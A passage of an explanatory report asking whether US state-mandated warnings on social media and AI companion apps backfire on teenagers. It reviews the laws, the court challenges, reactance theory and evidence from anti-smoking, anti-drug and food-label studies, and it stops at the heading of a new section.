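# Do required on-screen warnings about social media and AI companions backfire on teenagers?

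## What the laws require, and what would count as a backfire

A mandatory on-screen warning is a message about a product's risks that a government requires an app or website to show its users. Governments have long required similar warnings on cigarettes and alcohol. Since 2024, four US states (Colorado, Minnesota, California and New York) have passed laws requiring them on social media. New York and California have also passed laws on AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Both states require companion apps to remind teenage users at set intervals that they are talking to a machine.

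Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with teenagers in mind, hoping that a warning would make them think about the risk and use the product less, or more carefully. A warning can backfire if a teenager resents it and keeps using the product out of stubbornness, takes it as a sign that the product is exciting, or feels worse after reading it. Whether the required messages have any of these effects depends on exactly what appears on the screen, which varies considerably between laws.

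### From Murthy's call to the state laws

The social media laws originated in a June 2024 opinion piece in *The New York Times* by Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, the federal government's leading voice on public health. He wrote that it was "time to require a surgeon general's warning label on social media platforms" (quoted in MediaPost's *Minnesota Passes Bill Requiring Social Media Warnings*). He cited tobacco research, which he said showed "that warning labels can increase awareness and change behavior" (quoted in Ratnam 2026, *State Mandated Social Media Warning Labels Open New Front in Battle*).

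The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) compares Murthy's call to the one a predecessor made about cigarettes in 1964, and legislators in the New York State Senate compared their labels to warnings that tobacco causes cancer. Congress has not passed a label law. The Stop the Scroll Act, which would show users a warning every time they open an app, stalled in the session that ended in 2024, and its sponsors have since reintroduced it.

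### What a teenager would see on social media

Minnesota requires the most frequent label. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Mental Health Warning Label* (2025), it appears each time a user of any age opens a social media platform, and stays until the user leaves or acknowledges the potential for harm and chooses to continue. The statute sets no minimum display time, so users could dismiss the label almost at once, but they can't turn it off permanently. The label must also give the number of a crisis line.

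The Minnesota Department of Health supplies the wording in its *Minnesota Social Media Mental Health Warning Label Guidelines* (2026). The text opens, in capitals, with a notice that the State of Minnesota requires the message. This is followed by a warning that "some studies have shown that too much social media use is linked to" anxiety, depression and other symptoms, and to harm to diet, sleep and body image. The text ends with the contact details of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. This single text, dated 1 June 2026, replaced a menu of about forty sample labels that the department had issued in February. Many of the samples gave a practical tip, such as setting a time limit or turning off alerts. Others were critical of the company, such as "This platform is designed to keep you scrolling." The June text contains no advice on using the app and no criticism of its maker.

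California chose fewer, longer interruptions. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 56* (2025), a label would appear once a day when a user first opens a platform that runs an addictive feed. It would fill at least a quarter of the screen for at least ten seconds, unless the user clicks an "X" to close it. After three hours of active use that day, and at least hourly after that, a second label would fill at least three quarters of the screen for at least thirty seconds, with no way to skip it. This second label is a strict example of an interstitial, or pop-up, a message that covers the screen until the user dismisses it or waits it out.

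New York's timetable is nearly identical, except that users cannot bypass the ten-second label either, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1522* (2026). The law applies to platforms that offer an addictive feed, autoplay or infinite scroll, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1520* (2026) defines as a page that keeps loading new content as the user scrolls. In both states a company may omit the label only if it has reasonably determined that the user is over 17, so a platform that cannot tell will have to show it to adults as well.

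The two states' warnings also differ in wording. Both attribute the warning to the Surgeon General and concede that social media "may have benefits for some young users". The New York State Senate's *Requirement for warning labels* (2026) then warns that "excessive use may be associated with significant mental health harms". California's version, which Stanford researchers have tested, warns that social media "is associated with" such harms, without New York's qualifiers "excessive" and "may". It adds that social media "has not been proven safe for young users", a standard few teenage pastimes would meet, since hardly anyone has tried to prove them safe.

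Colorado passed its law first, in 2024, and did not prescribe the warning's wording. Ungovr, a site that summarises technology laws, describes a notification that appears when users under 18 have spent an hour on a platform within 24 hours, or whenever they use it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and then repeats every 30 minutes. It had to cover the effects of social media on the developing brain and on young people's health, based on peer-reviewed articles or the state's resource bank. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires the half-hourly repeat "if" the platform establishes the notification function, which suggests that companies had some choice about how to comply.

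| Law | Who sees it | First message | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, social media | All users | At every opening, until the user leaves or accepts the risk | Next opening |
| Colorado, social media | Under-18s | After one hour's use in 24, or at night | Every 30 minutes |
| California, social media | Everyone not reasonably judged over 17 | Daily, 10 seconds, user can close it | After 3 hours' use, then hourly, 30 seconds, no skipping |
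| New York, social media | Everyone not reasonably judged over 17 | Daily, 10 seconds, no skipping | After 3 hours' use, then hourly, 30 seconds, no skipping |
| New York, AI companions | All users | At the start of an interaction, at most once a day | At least every 3 hours of continuing interaction |
| California, AI companions | Known minors (adults only if the bot could pass for human) | Disclosure that the user is interacting with AI | At least every 3 hours of continuing interaction |

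Some of the required warnings would take up very little of a teenager's time on social media. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who sponsored California's bill, told Ratnam that the average teenager spends 4.8 hours a day on social media. If a New York teenager spent all of that on one platform, the labels would appear at the start, at three hours and at four, for a total of seventy seconds, or about 0.4 per cent of the time. If the teenager split that time evenly among three apps, no app would reach the three-hour mark, so the teenager would see three ten-second labels and never see the large one. In Minnesota, a teenager who opened an app thirty times a day would see the label thirty times, perhaps for a second each. A finding about one of these experiences does not automatically apply to the others.

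Another California law regulates the product instead of adding a message to it. Lecher (2026) reports in *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* that the law's ban on addictive features for minors takes effect in January 2027, and that Meta, TikTok and Google are fighting it in federal court.

### What a companion app has to tell its users

The companion laws came into force earlier. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice can be spoken or written and is required no more than once a day. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to notify adults only if a reasonable person might otherwise take the chatbot for a human. Operators must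 tell users they know to be minors that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. They must also disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Both states require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

Neither legislature specified the notice's wording, how many seconds it must stay up or how much of the screen it must fill. A line of text in the chat window could meet the requirement if it is clear and conspicuous. A teenager who talks to an AI companion in several half-hour stretches would see only the opening notice.

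The content also differs, because a social media label warns of danger, while a reminder that a chatbot is not human states a fact most users already know. The reminder gives a rebellious teenager little to rebel against, but it interrupts what may feel like a conversation with a friend, and some researchers argue that it can hurt the people most attached to the chatbot. The GUARD Act, a 2025 federal bill, would instead bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.

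### Where the social media laws stand in court

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, has sued over all four social media laws. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announces the latest suit, and on the same page NetChoice lists the Minnesota, California and New York cases under "Censorship Labels."

It has won so far in Colorado. In *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado granted a preliminary injunction, which stops a law from taking effect while the case continues. The state appealed, and 42 other states and the District of Columbia supported it in a brief led by Utah. Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal on 2 December 2026, according to WLF's *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), a notice from a legal foundation that had argued against the law.

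Minnesota's label was due on 1 July 2026, but the law was on hold that day (Hoggard, 2026, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*). In August the state asked the judge to dismiss the challenge. NetChoice challenged California's law in October (Bilyk, 2026, *'No 1st Amend exception for CA'*) and New York's on 13 November. The California and New York laws are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

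All four cases concern compelled speech. The First Amendment generally bars a government from forcing private speakers to deliver its message, but courts allow more room when a business must disclose only plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells. The parties disagree about whether the warnings meet that description. Colorado called its required content "factual, research-based information" in a court filing (quoted in MediaPost, *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings*, 2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology and other digital rights groups called it "neither factual nor uncontroversial" (MediaPost, *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law*, 2026). Judge William Martínez thought the state's goal "laudable" but held that Colorado may not pursue it by "compelling social media companies to speak its expressive messages" (quoted in the Denver Gazette).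 In its challenge to New York's law, NetChoice also argues that repeated notices nobody can skip obstruct access to lawful speech, and that the state could run its own education campaign (*Tech group challenges New York's social media warning law ahead of January*, 2026). Minnesota's attorney general sees "little risk that the Act will chill speech", according to his response (quoted in MediaPost, *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate*, 2026).

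Little of this litigation concerns how a warning affects teenagers, but it does limit the evidence. Because court rulings or start dates have delayed the labels, researchers have not been able to study a state's teenagers over a year of seeing one. The evidence has to come from experiments, warnings on other products, and prompts that apps already use.

### Three ways to do harm

A warning backfires if it causes people, on average or in some identifiable group, to use the product more, want it more, or end up worse off than they would have with no warning. One of these outcomes can occur without the others.

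Increased use is the easiest kind of backfire to picture and, in principle, to measure, through minutes in the app, number of openings or new accounts. The comparison is with what similar teenagers would have done without the label. A rise in use after a law takes effect is not a backfire if use would have risen faster without the law. Even if use falls, the label may still have backfired, because use might otherwise have fallen further.

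A label can also make a product more appealing without immediately changing anyone's behaviour. A twelve-year-old without an account may see the warning on a cousin's phone and conclude that the app is for older, bolder people, but usage data won't show the effect until she can sign up. Researchers look for this kind of backfire by asking people to rate or choose between labelled and unlabelled products.

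A warning could also backfire by causing distress or dependence. A label might frighten an anxious teenager who had been using the app without trouble, or make a heavy user ashamed without making it any easier to stop. In a companion app, the user might take the reminder as a rejection and feel lonelier or depend on the companion more. These teenagers may well use the app less and still be worse off, so researchers who measured only minutes of use would mistake the harm for a success. Conversely, Minnesota's crisis number could help a teenager even if she never uses the app less.

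A warning that has no effect has failed, but it has not backfired. Much of the expert scepticism about these laws is about whether the warnings will work at all. Rachel Rodgers, a psychologist at Northeastern University, told Ratnam that teenagers probably already know heavy use can harm them, so a label gives them no new information. She pointed to France, which in 2017 began requiring labels on advertisements with digitally altered models, and said people still compare themselves with the pictures. This suggests that the labels are ineffective, but not that they made French readers admire the pictures more.

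### From noticing to wellbeing

For a label to help, a teenager has to notice it, understand it and believe it. She then has to intend to act on it, do so, and keep doing so, and the change has to improve her life. Studies measure different steps in this sequence, and people drop out at each one, so a strong result at an early step is weak evidence that the label improves teenagers' lives.

Much of the case for labels rests on measures of what people intend or think. Murthy cited a survey in which 76 per cent of parents said that a warning from the Surgeon General would lead them to limit or monitor their children's time on social media. These parents were stating an intention about a label they had not seen. Many studies stop at perceived effectiveness, which is people's rating of how much a message discourages them. Such ratings are easy to collect and help designers choose between wordings,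 but they measure opinions about a message's effect rather than the effect itself.

Ratnam cites a 2021 randomised trial by researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and elsewhere, in which graphic labels on cigarette packs worsened smokers' opinion of cigarettes but did not change how many quit or how much they smoked.

A warning may change how teenagers use social media without first changing what they believe about their mental health. Olivia Kanavati, a 17-year-old from a suburb of Minneapolis and St Paul, uses an app that makes her take a deep breath before she can open social media. She told a reporter, in WBHM's *Mental health warnings on social media* (2025), that a label would help people pause and ask themselves "why am I doing this?" If the pause is what works, the words on the label may hardly matter.

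Better mental health is the hardest effect to show. California's legislators cited research that found double the risk of poor mental health among young people who spend at least three hours a day on social media, the same threshold as for the long label. But this is an association, and some of it may arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. If so, a label that reduced their hours would improve their mental health less than the association suggests.

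### Measuring the effect, and what an average hides

Nobody can observe the same teenager on the same evening both with and without a warning, so researchers use randomised trials. They assign each participant at random either to see the warning or to join a control group that does not. With enough participants, the two groups will be much alike in age, mood, habits and stubbornness. If they then behave differently, by more than chance would explain, the warning caused the difference. Comparing teenagers before and after a law gives weaker evidence, because exams, holidays and new apps change their habits at the same time.

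What a trial can show depends on its control group. If the warned group sees a ten-second label and the control group sees nothing, any difference between them could come from the words or from the wait. Showing the control group a blank panel for ten seconds isolates the effect of the words.

Researchers often report the result as an effect size, written *d*. It is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If the control group averages 120 minutes a day, the warned group averages 108, and the standard deviation is 60 minutes, *d* is 12/60, or 0.2. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. At 0.2, the groups overlap almost entirely. If minutes follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the warned teenagers use the app less than the average unwarned one, compared with 50 per cent if the warning had no effect.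 An effect of that size could still matter across a whole state. The outcome measured also matters, since a *d* of 0.5 on a rating of how worrying a label looks is not comparable with a *d* of 0.5 on minutes of use.

An average can completely hide a backfire. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 teenagers would open a certain app this evening if they saw no warning. The warning deters 60 of them but makes 20 of the others curious or annoyed enough to open it. The total falls to 460, so the average shows only a net drop of 40, although the warning backfired for 20 teenagers.

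In a trial with 1,000 warned teenagers and a control group of 1,000 similar teenagers, researchers would see 460 users in the warned group and 500 in the control group. They would not see that the warning put off 60 teenagers and drew in 20, because they can't know what any one teenager would have done in the other group. The figures would be the same if the warning had put off 40 and drawn in nobody, or put off 240 and drawn in 200. The net effect is also uncertain. If the warning had no effect, chance alone would still produce a gap of 40 or more, in either direction, about one time in fourteen with groups of this size.

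The researchers can learn more if they predict which teenagers the warning will prompt to open the app. Suppose a questionnaire before the trial identifies 100 of every 1,000 teenagers as strongly disliking being told what to do. Suppose also that this group includes all 20 of the teenagers whom the warning prompts to open the app, but only 2 of the 60 whom it puts off. Without the warning, 50 of the 100 would open the app, and with it 68 do. Among the other 900, the number falls from 450 to 392. The trial now shows a clear backfire in one group and a clear benefit in the other. But the researchers have to name the group before they look at the results. If they try twenty ways of dividing the sample afterwards, they will usually find at least one group in which the warning seems, by chance, to have done harm.

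## How a warning provokes resistance

People who expect warnings to backfire on teenagers usually think teenagers will resent being warned. Psychologists call the urge to resist psychological reactance. When a message seems to threaten a person's freedom, the person feels driven to defend or regain it. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and he and Sharon Brehm developed it in a 1981 book, *Psychological Reactance*.

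### From a threatened freedom to a reaction

The theory has four parts, each causing the next: a freedom, a threat to it, reactance, and an attempt to restore the freedom. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, a study of messages urging Swiss residents to cut their carbon emissions, describes this sequence.

A warning provokes resistance only if the person believes they are free to do something and cares about that freedom. According to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, people may also want to stay free to hold an opinion, change it or avoid taking sides. A teenager who has no interest in TikTok loses no freedom she cares about when a label criticises it, so under the theory, she has no reason to resist.

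Anything that makes the freedom harder to exercise can threaten it, including an attempt at persuasion. Brehm expected reactance to grow with the importance of the freedom and the severity of the threat. The words of a social media label may pressure a teenager to stop scrolling, and a screen she cannot skip prevents her from scrolling while it is displayed. She might agree with New York's warning and still resent the thirty-second wait.

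Reactance is an unpleasant state that combines anger with critical thoughts about the message. An annoyed teenager may argue to herself that her grades are fine and that her parents are on their phones all evening.

She can get rid of the feeling by restoring her freedom. The most direct way is to do what the message discourages, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?* describes two other ways, disparaging the source of the message and arguing against its content.

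People may also come to value the threatened option more. In 1972 Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami, banned products containing phosphates, and some residents smuggled phosphate detergent in from neighbouring counties. Mazis asked people in Miami and in Tampa, a control city, how well phosphate detergents cleaned, and the Miami residents rated them higher. *Counterfinality*, which recounts the case, suggests another explanation, that people tend to think something works better if it has a drawback. The case also concerns a ban, which threatens freedom much more than a warning does.

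The effect of a warning law depends on how people restore their sense of freedom. A teenager who calls the Surgeon General clueless and then puts her phone away has restored it without harming herself. If she restores it by scrolling for longer, the warning has backfired.

*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* identifies two motives for resistance besides reactance: reluctance to change and concern about being deceived. A teenager might ignore a label because she likes her routine, or reject it because she finds the evidence weak, without feeling that anyone is telling her what to do. Gentler wording would probably do little to persuade her.

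### How researchers measure resistance

According to *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames*, Brehm argued that researchers could not measure reactance directly and had to infer it from its effects. This made the theory hard to test, because demand for a forbidden product could rise for several reasons. In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tested messages about flossing and drinking. They concluded that reactance is a combination of anger and negative thoughts, and that researchers can measure both by asking people.

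Many studies now use their approach. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, people rated four statements about threat, such as "The message tried to make a decision for me." They then rated how irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry they felt, and how unfavourable, negative and bad their thoughts had been. The reactance score is the average of those seven ratings. Researchers score the threat statements separately because, in the theory, a sense of threat causes reactance. Pooled results from many experiments support that order, according to a summary in *Narcissistic Self-Regulation and Norm Framing in Everyday Playground Encounters*.

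Dillard and Shen asked people to list their thoughts. *Reactance to Social Authority in Entertainment-Education Media* favors rating scales because they are more practical in large samples. But they are also cruder, because a reader who calmly decides that a warning is wrong will report negative thoughts, just as a furious one will.

These questions measure state reactance, the response to one message at one moment. Trait reactance is a person's general tendency to respond that way. The psychologist Sung-Mook Hong devised a widely used questionnaire to measure it, which asks people how much they agree, for example, that regulations make them want to resist or that advice makes them want to do the opposite. Researchers can give teenagers this questionnaire before showing them a warning, and use the results to predict which group the warning will backfire with.

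### Whether teenagers are especially prone to it

Adolescents are starting to make choices that their parents used to control, so they may be quick to notice a threat to that freedom. Gonzalez, Sari and colleagues (2025), in *Indonesian Adolescents' Perceptions of Front-of-Package Labels on Packaged Food and Drinks*, point out that teenagers may link healthy food with home and parents, and unhealthy food with pleasure and independence. A warning about unhealthy food could then make eating it seem even more like a way to assert independence.

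Some direct evidence suggests that resistance grows during the school years. In *Adolescent Reactance and Anti-Smoking Campaigns* (2003), Joseph Grandpre and colleagues showed messages for and against smoking to American pupils in grades 4, 7 and 10 (roughly ages 9 to 16). Some messages stated their conclusion outright and others left pupils to draw it. Older pupils showed more reactance, particularly to the explicit messages. But the study measured reactions to the messages, not whether pupils smoked in the following months.

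Many campaigns against smoking have succeeded with teenagers. *The Real Cost*, a campaign by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), stressed the harms of smoking. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* linked it to an estimated 348,398 fewer 11- to 18-year-olds taking up smoking between 2014 and 2016. In *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence*, a review of many studies, mass media campaigns had more consistent results with young people than with adults. Most of the studies of young people found that campaigns cut the odds of starting to smoke by 20 to 40 per cent. These findings are mostly observational, and deciding not to start is easier than quitting, but they are evidence against the idea that teenagers' reactance usually outweighs a warning's other effects.

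### Wanting the cream cheese and eating it

*Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption* (Bushman, 1998) tested a warning that cited the Surgeon General, as the New York and California labels do. Bushman invited 360 psychology students to what he described as a taste test of cream cheese. Each student saw a full-fat, a reduced-fat and a fat-free version. A third of the students saw no labels. Another third saw a label giving the share of calories from fat, which was 90 per cent for the full-fat version. The rest saw the same information followed by a warning that the Surgeon General had determined that eating high-fat food increases the risk of heart disease. Students rated how much they wanted to taste each cheese and then chose one to eat.

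Bushman predicted that the warning would make students want the full-fat cheese more than the information label did, and the ratings differed slightly in that direction (*d* = 0.18). Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. He concluded that warning people "only made them want to eat the fatty product more."

That conclusion holds only in comparison with the information label. Students who saw no label wanted the full-fat cheese most, although chance could easily explain the small gap between their ratings and the warned group's. A backfire would require the warning to raise desire above the no-label level, and it did not. The information label lowered desire (*d* = 0.27), but the warning, which contained the same information, did not clearly do so. Reactance to the added words might have cancelled the effect of the information. Bushman could only infer this, because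 he left out questions about threatened freedom for fear of revealing the study's purpose.

Students who saw the warning label chose lower-fat cheese than students who saw no label (*d* = 0.24), as did students whose label gave only the information (*d* = 0.22). The warned students wanted the full-fat cheese about as much as those who saw no label, but they were less likely to eat it.

Bushman had expected this gap between wanting and eating. In a 1996 experiment, he and Angela Stack had found that warnings attracted viewers to violent television. He reasoned that people find it easier to believe that television violence affects only others than that fat clogs only other people's arteries. Social media is probably closer to television, since a teenager can easily believe that it harms only other people's mental health. Bushman also thought that labels work best when people have a cheap and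 acceptable alternative. His students had a lower-fat cheese in front of them, but a teenager whose friends are all on Instagram has no comparable substitute.

Teenagers' opinions of a label can also be a poor guide to its effect. Gonzalez and colleagues showed three kinds of food label to 46 Indonesians aged 12 to 18 in eight discussion groups. Participants liked the traffic-light label best but thought the black warning label was more likely to discourage them from buying unhealthy food. These were perceptions of effectiveness, so the study shows only that teenagers can dislike a warning and still expect it to work.

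*Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms*, a review, summarises a larger 2013 study by Alvaro of 2,993 adolescents who watched television advertisements against marijuana. Among those who had already used marijuana, the ones who thought better of the advertisements used less of it at the follow-up survey a year later. Opinion of the advertisements did not predict later use among the 87 per cent who had never tried it. The link among users doesn't show that disliking an advertisement causes people to use more, because those who already intend to keep smoking marijuana may dislike advertisements against it for that reason.

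### Campaigns that may have backfired

The US government's National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign is the best-known case of a public campaign said to have backfired on teenagers. Congress gave it more than $1.2 billion between 1998 and 2004. Its advertisements taught young people how to refuse drugs, told them that most of their peers did not use them and, especially from 2002, stressed the harms of marijuana. The average young person could expect to see about two and a half of these advertisements a week.

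Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths*, interviewed a nationally representative sample of young people at home up to four times between 1999 and 2004, with 8,117 in the first round and 5,126 in the fourth. Most analyses found no effect. But in one round, those who had seen more of the campaign's advertisements were less firmly against using marijuana at the next interview, and sensed less disapproval of it around them. Those who had seen more by the third round were also more likely to have started using marijuana by the fourth.

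Hornik and colleagues report a gamma of 0.11 for the link between seeing more advertisements and starting marijuana, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no association. At that value, if one teenager saw more advertisements than another and only one of them started using marijuana, the one who saw more would be the one who started about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no link. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.00 to 0.22, so the data are compatible with no link.

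Because the campaign was national, the evaluators could not randomly assign some teenagers to go without it, and they had no survey from before it began. Instead, they used propensity scores. They estimated how likely each young person was to have seen many advertisements, based on background factors such as family, schooling and television habits, and compared people with similar scores. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged the results credible in *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006). But the method adjusts only for differences that the survey recorded. Exposure was also measured by what people recalled seeing, and a teenager already curious about marijuana may remember more advertisements about it.

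The evaluators also ran many comparisons, so a few of the unfavourable results could be due to chance. But they found unfavourable links in most of the major subgroups, according to a passage from their 2006 report quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*. Because the subgroups came from a single sample, their agreement is weaker support than agreement among separate studies would be. The evaluation is good evidence that the campaign did not reduce marijuana use and weak evidence that it increased use.

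Even if the campaign did harm, reactance may not have been the reason. Young people who recalled more of the advertisements were more likely to believe that their peers regularly used marijuana, and the evaluators thought this belief might explain the harm. An anti-drug advertisement can lead teenagers to think that many people take drugs without making them feel threatened or angry. According to GAO, young people also had favourable impressions of the advertisements, which suggests that resentment was not widespread. The links between the advertisements and starting marijuana were strongest among 12½- to 13-year-olds, girls, African Americans and young people at lower risk of drug use, whereas reactance theory would predict the strongest links among the most defiant teenagers.

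Tobacco companies have run their own campaigns to discourage young people from smoking. Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising*, compared television ratings in 75 media markets with school surveys of 103,172 students. Ratings show how many of the advertisements the average young person in an area saw, so the study did not rely on students remembering them. Advertisements aimed at young people had little relation to smoking. In grades 10 and 12, however, each extra advertisement aimed at parents over the previous four months was associated with 12 per cent higher odds of having smoked in the past month. If 20 per cent of students would otherwise have smoked, that would be a rise to about 22 per cent. In areas with more exposure to the advertisements aimed at parents, students in these grades also thought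 smoking less harmful and were more inclined to smoke in future.

The sample was much larger than the drug campaign study's, but the causal claim is still open to doubt. Wakefield and colleagues controlled for tobacco policies and other anti-smoking advertising, but areas with more of the companies' advertisements may have differed in unmeasured ways. Reactance is a possible explanation, since a 16-year-old might resent a cigarette company advising her parents about her. But reactance should also have caused resistance to the advertisements that addressed teenagers directly, and those did no measurable harm.

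Randomised trials measure the average effect of such campaigns more reliably, though on far fewer people. *Media campaigns for the prevention of illicit drug use in young people*, a Cochrane systematic review by Ferri, Allara and colleagues (2013), found almost no difference in drug use across the five trials that could be combined, which had 5,470 participants. The standardised difference, which can be read like *d*, was −0.02, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.12, according to a summary of the review by the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA), also titled *Media campaigns for the prevention of illicit drug use in young people*. Those figures fit either a modest benefit or a modest harm. Another account of the Cochrane work, Allara and Faggiano's *Are mass-media campaigns effective in preventing drug use?*, counted four campaigns with some evidence of benefit and two with evidence of harm.

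The content of a campaign may explain some of this variation. The US government later replaced its anti-drug advertisements, which had warned about consequences and taught refusal, with an aspirational campaign called *Above the Influence*. In a study quoted by Drug Policy Facts, young people who had seen more of the new campaign were less likely to start using marijuana. Like the earlier evaluation, the study is weakened by its reliance on what people reported seeing.

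### Wording, source and choice

If reactance begins with a sense of threat, a message that sounds less like an order should provoke less reactance. *Don't touch that dial* tested this on about 500 people with messages about changes to smart thermostat settings, written in four styles. Style accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in how threatened people felt, 8 per cent for anger and under 5 per cent for negative thoughts. Wording therefore affected anger and negative thoughts less than the sense of threat, and it might affect behaviour even less.

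Giving people a reason for the change also reduced the anger they reported (1.49 against 1.77 without a reason, *d* ≈ 0.3) and their negative thoughts (2.44 against 2.83, *d* ≈ 0.4). The evidence that a reason made people feel less threatened was weaker.

By these standards the warnings in New York, California and Minnesota are fairly mild, since all give a health reason and none orders a teenager to stop. The least gentle part of Minnesota's warning is its opening notice that the state requires the message. This could annoy a teenager who dislikes government advice, but it might also keep her from blaming the app.

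A warning from an authority puts more pressure on the reader, which should increase reactance, but it may also be easier to believe. Bushman's experiment does not show which effect is larger, because his warning differed from his information label in its source and also added the word "Warning" and the statement about heart disease. As Bushman acknowledged, either the source or the health risk could have caused any reactance. A better test would compare the same sentence with and without the Surgeon General's name.

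Reminding people that they are free to refuse can make them more willing to agree. Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual showed this in 2000 by adding such a reminder when they asked strangers for something. Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that the technique generally worked, but less well when people did not have to decide on the spot. Most of this research concerns requests for help or money, so it is only indirect evidence about health warnings.

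Minnesota's label comes closest to reminding users that they are free to choose, since it offers them a choice. But they must acknowledge harm to continue, which a reluctant teenager might see as a forced confession. If being able to refuse reduces reactance, New York's daily label, which nobody can close, should provoke more reactance than California's, even if the wording were identical.

### Turning resistance against the seller

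A campaign can also try to use teenagers' dislike of being controlled, by showing them that a company is trying to control them. The American *truth* campaign, launched in 2000, did this with cigarettes, using rebellious-looking young people who exposed the tobacco industry's marketing and its efforts to hide the health effects of smoking. In the same period, the tobacco industry paid for a television campaign called "Think. Don't Smoke", in which clean-living role models explained why they had decided not to smoke.

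Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, compared the *truth* and "Think. Don't Smoke" campaigns. They surveyed students in seven communities each year from 2000 to 2002 and analysed the 16,327 who took part all three times. Among those who did not smoke at the start, students who often saw *truth* had 25 per cent lower odds of becoming smokers than those who rarely or never saw it. They also had about half the odds of coming to expect that they would smoke soon. Students who often saw "Think. Don't Smoke" had 76 per cent higher odds of coming to expect this, but they were no more likely to start smoking. The campaign may have backfired on intentions, but this effect appeared in only one of the five measures of intention.

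The evidence for *truth* is weaker than these figures suggest. Davis and colleagues had planned an experiment in which randomly chosen communities received more *truth* advertising. The extra advertising barely raised awareness of the campaign and produced no significant differences in smoking between communities, so the researchers instead compared individual students by how often they remembered seeing the advertisements. Students who dislike smoking may be more likely to remember a campaign against it. Also, only 47 per cent of the original students completed all three surveys. The researchers gave more weight to students who resembled those who had dropped out, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences.

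These results also don't show that the tobacco industry's campaign failed because it provoked reactance. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* ranks a "Think. Don't Smoke" advertisement among the least effective it tested and argues that the campaign's "just say no" style provokes reactance. But participants criticised the advertisement's romance and humour, which suggests that they found it weak rather than bossy.

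Better evidence that exposing a seller can change behaviour comes from a randomised school trial about junk food. In *A values-alignment intervention protects adolescents from the effects of food marketing*, Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and Cintia Hinojosa (2019) presented junk food marketing to pupils as manipulative and unfair, so that eating well became a way to defy adults who were trying to control young people. The intervention weakened both boys' and girls' positive associations with the marketing, but cafeteria purchases clearly improved only among boys, who made healthier choices for at least three months. The trial supports a causal claim that the *truth* surveys cannot, but it tested a lesson about marketing rather than a warning label.

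One of the sample labels that Minnesota discarded made a similar point: "This platform is designed to keep you scrolling." Under reactance theory, a teenager who read that sentence might see the platform as the threat to her freedom and leave the app to assert her independence. Nobody has shown that one sentence on a screen can have the effect that a lesson had in Bryan's trial.

A related approach, called inoculation, shows people a weak version of a persuasive message and how to answer it, which is meant to prepare them to resist stronger ones. *Anti-industry beliefs and attitudes mediate the effect of culturally tailored anti-smoking messages* traces anti-industry campaigns such as *truth* to this idea. Inoculation requires people to feel threatened by the persuader, not by the person giving the warning.

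Alshakhsi, Al‐Thani and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents*, tried this with 50 pupils aged 11 to 15 at an international school in Qatar. The pupils read illustrated stories about young people who overused social media and learned which persuasive techniques the apps relied on, such as disappearing posts and like counts. One group of 20 then worked out their own ways to cope with each situation, while another 20 received ready-made advice. A control group of ten did neither. A second session followed two weeks later, and two weeks after that the pupils completed a questionnaire on problematic use, such as lying about time online or failing to cut back.

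On a scale from 9 to 45, the average score of the pupils who devised their own strategies fell from 21.3 to 17.9, a statistically significant drop. The average fell from 20.2 to 18.0 among those who received advice, which was not significant, and from 18.4 to 18.2 in the control group. The larger drop may not mean that teenagers do better when they work out their own defences, because all three groups finished within half a point of each other and the group that improved most had started with the highest score. High scores tend to fall on a second measurement even if nothing has changed. The control group was also about a year and a half older, on average, than the group that improved most.

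The experiment also cannot show that the pupils were resisting the apps. Alshakhsi and colleagues did not measure whether anyone felt threatened, and they note that without this they cannot tell inoculation from ordinary teaching about media. The outcome was self-reported, and pupils who had just taken part in two classes on overuse may have wanted to report less of it. The first class alone lasted about 45 minutes, whereas New York's daily label lasts ten seconds.

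## How a label can advertise what it warns about

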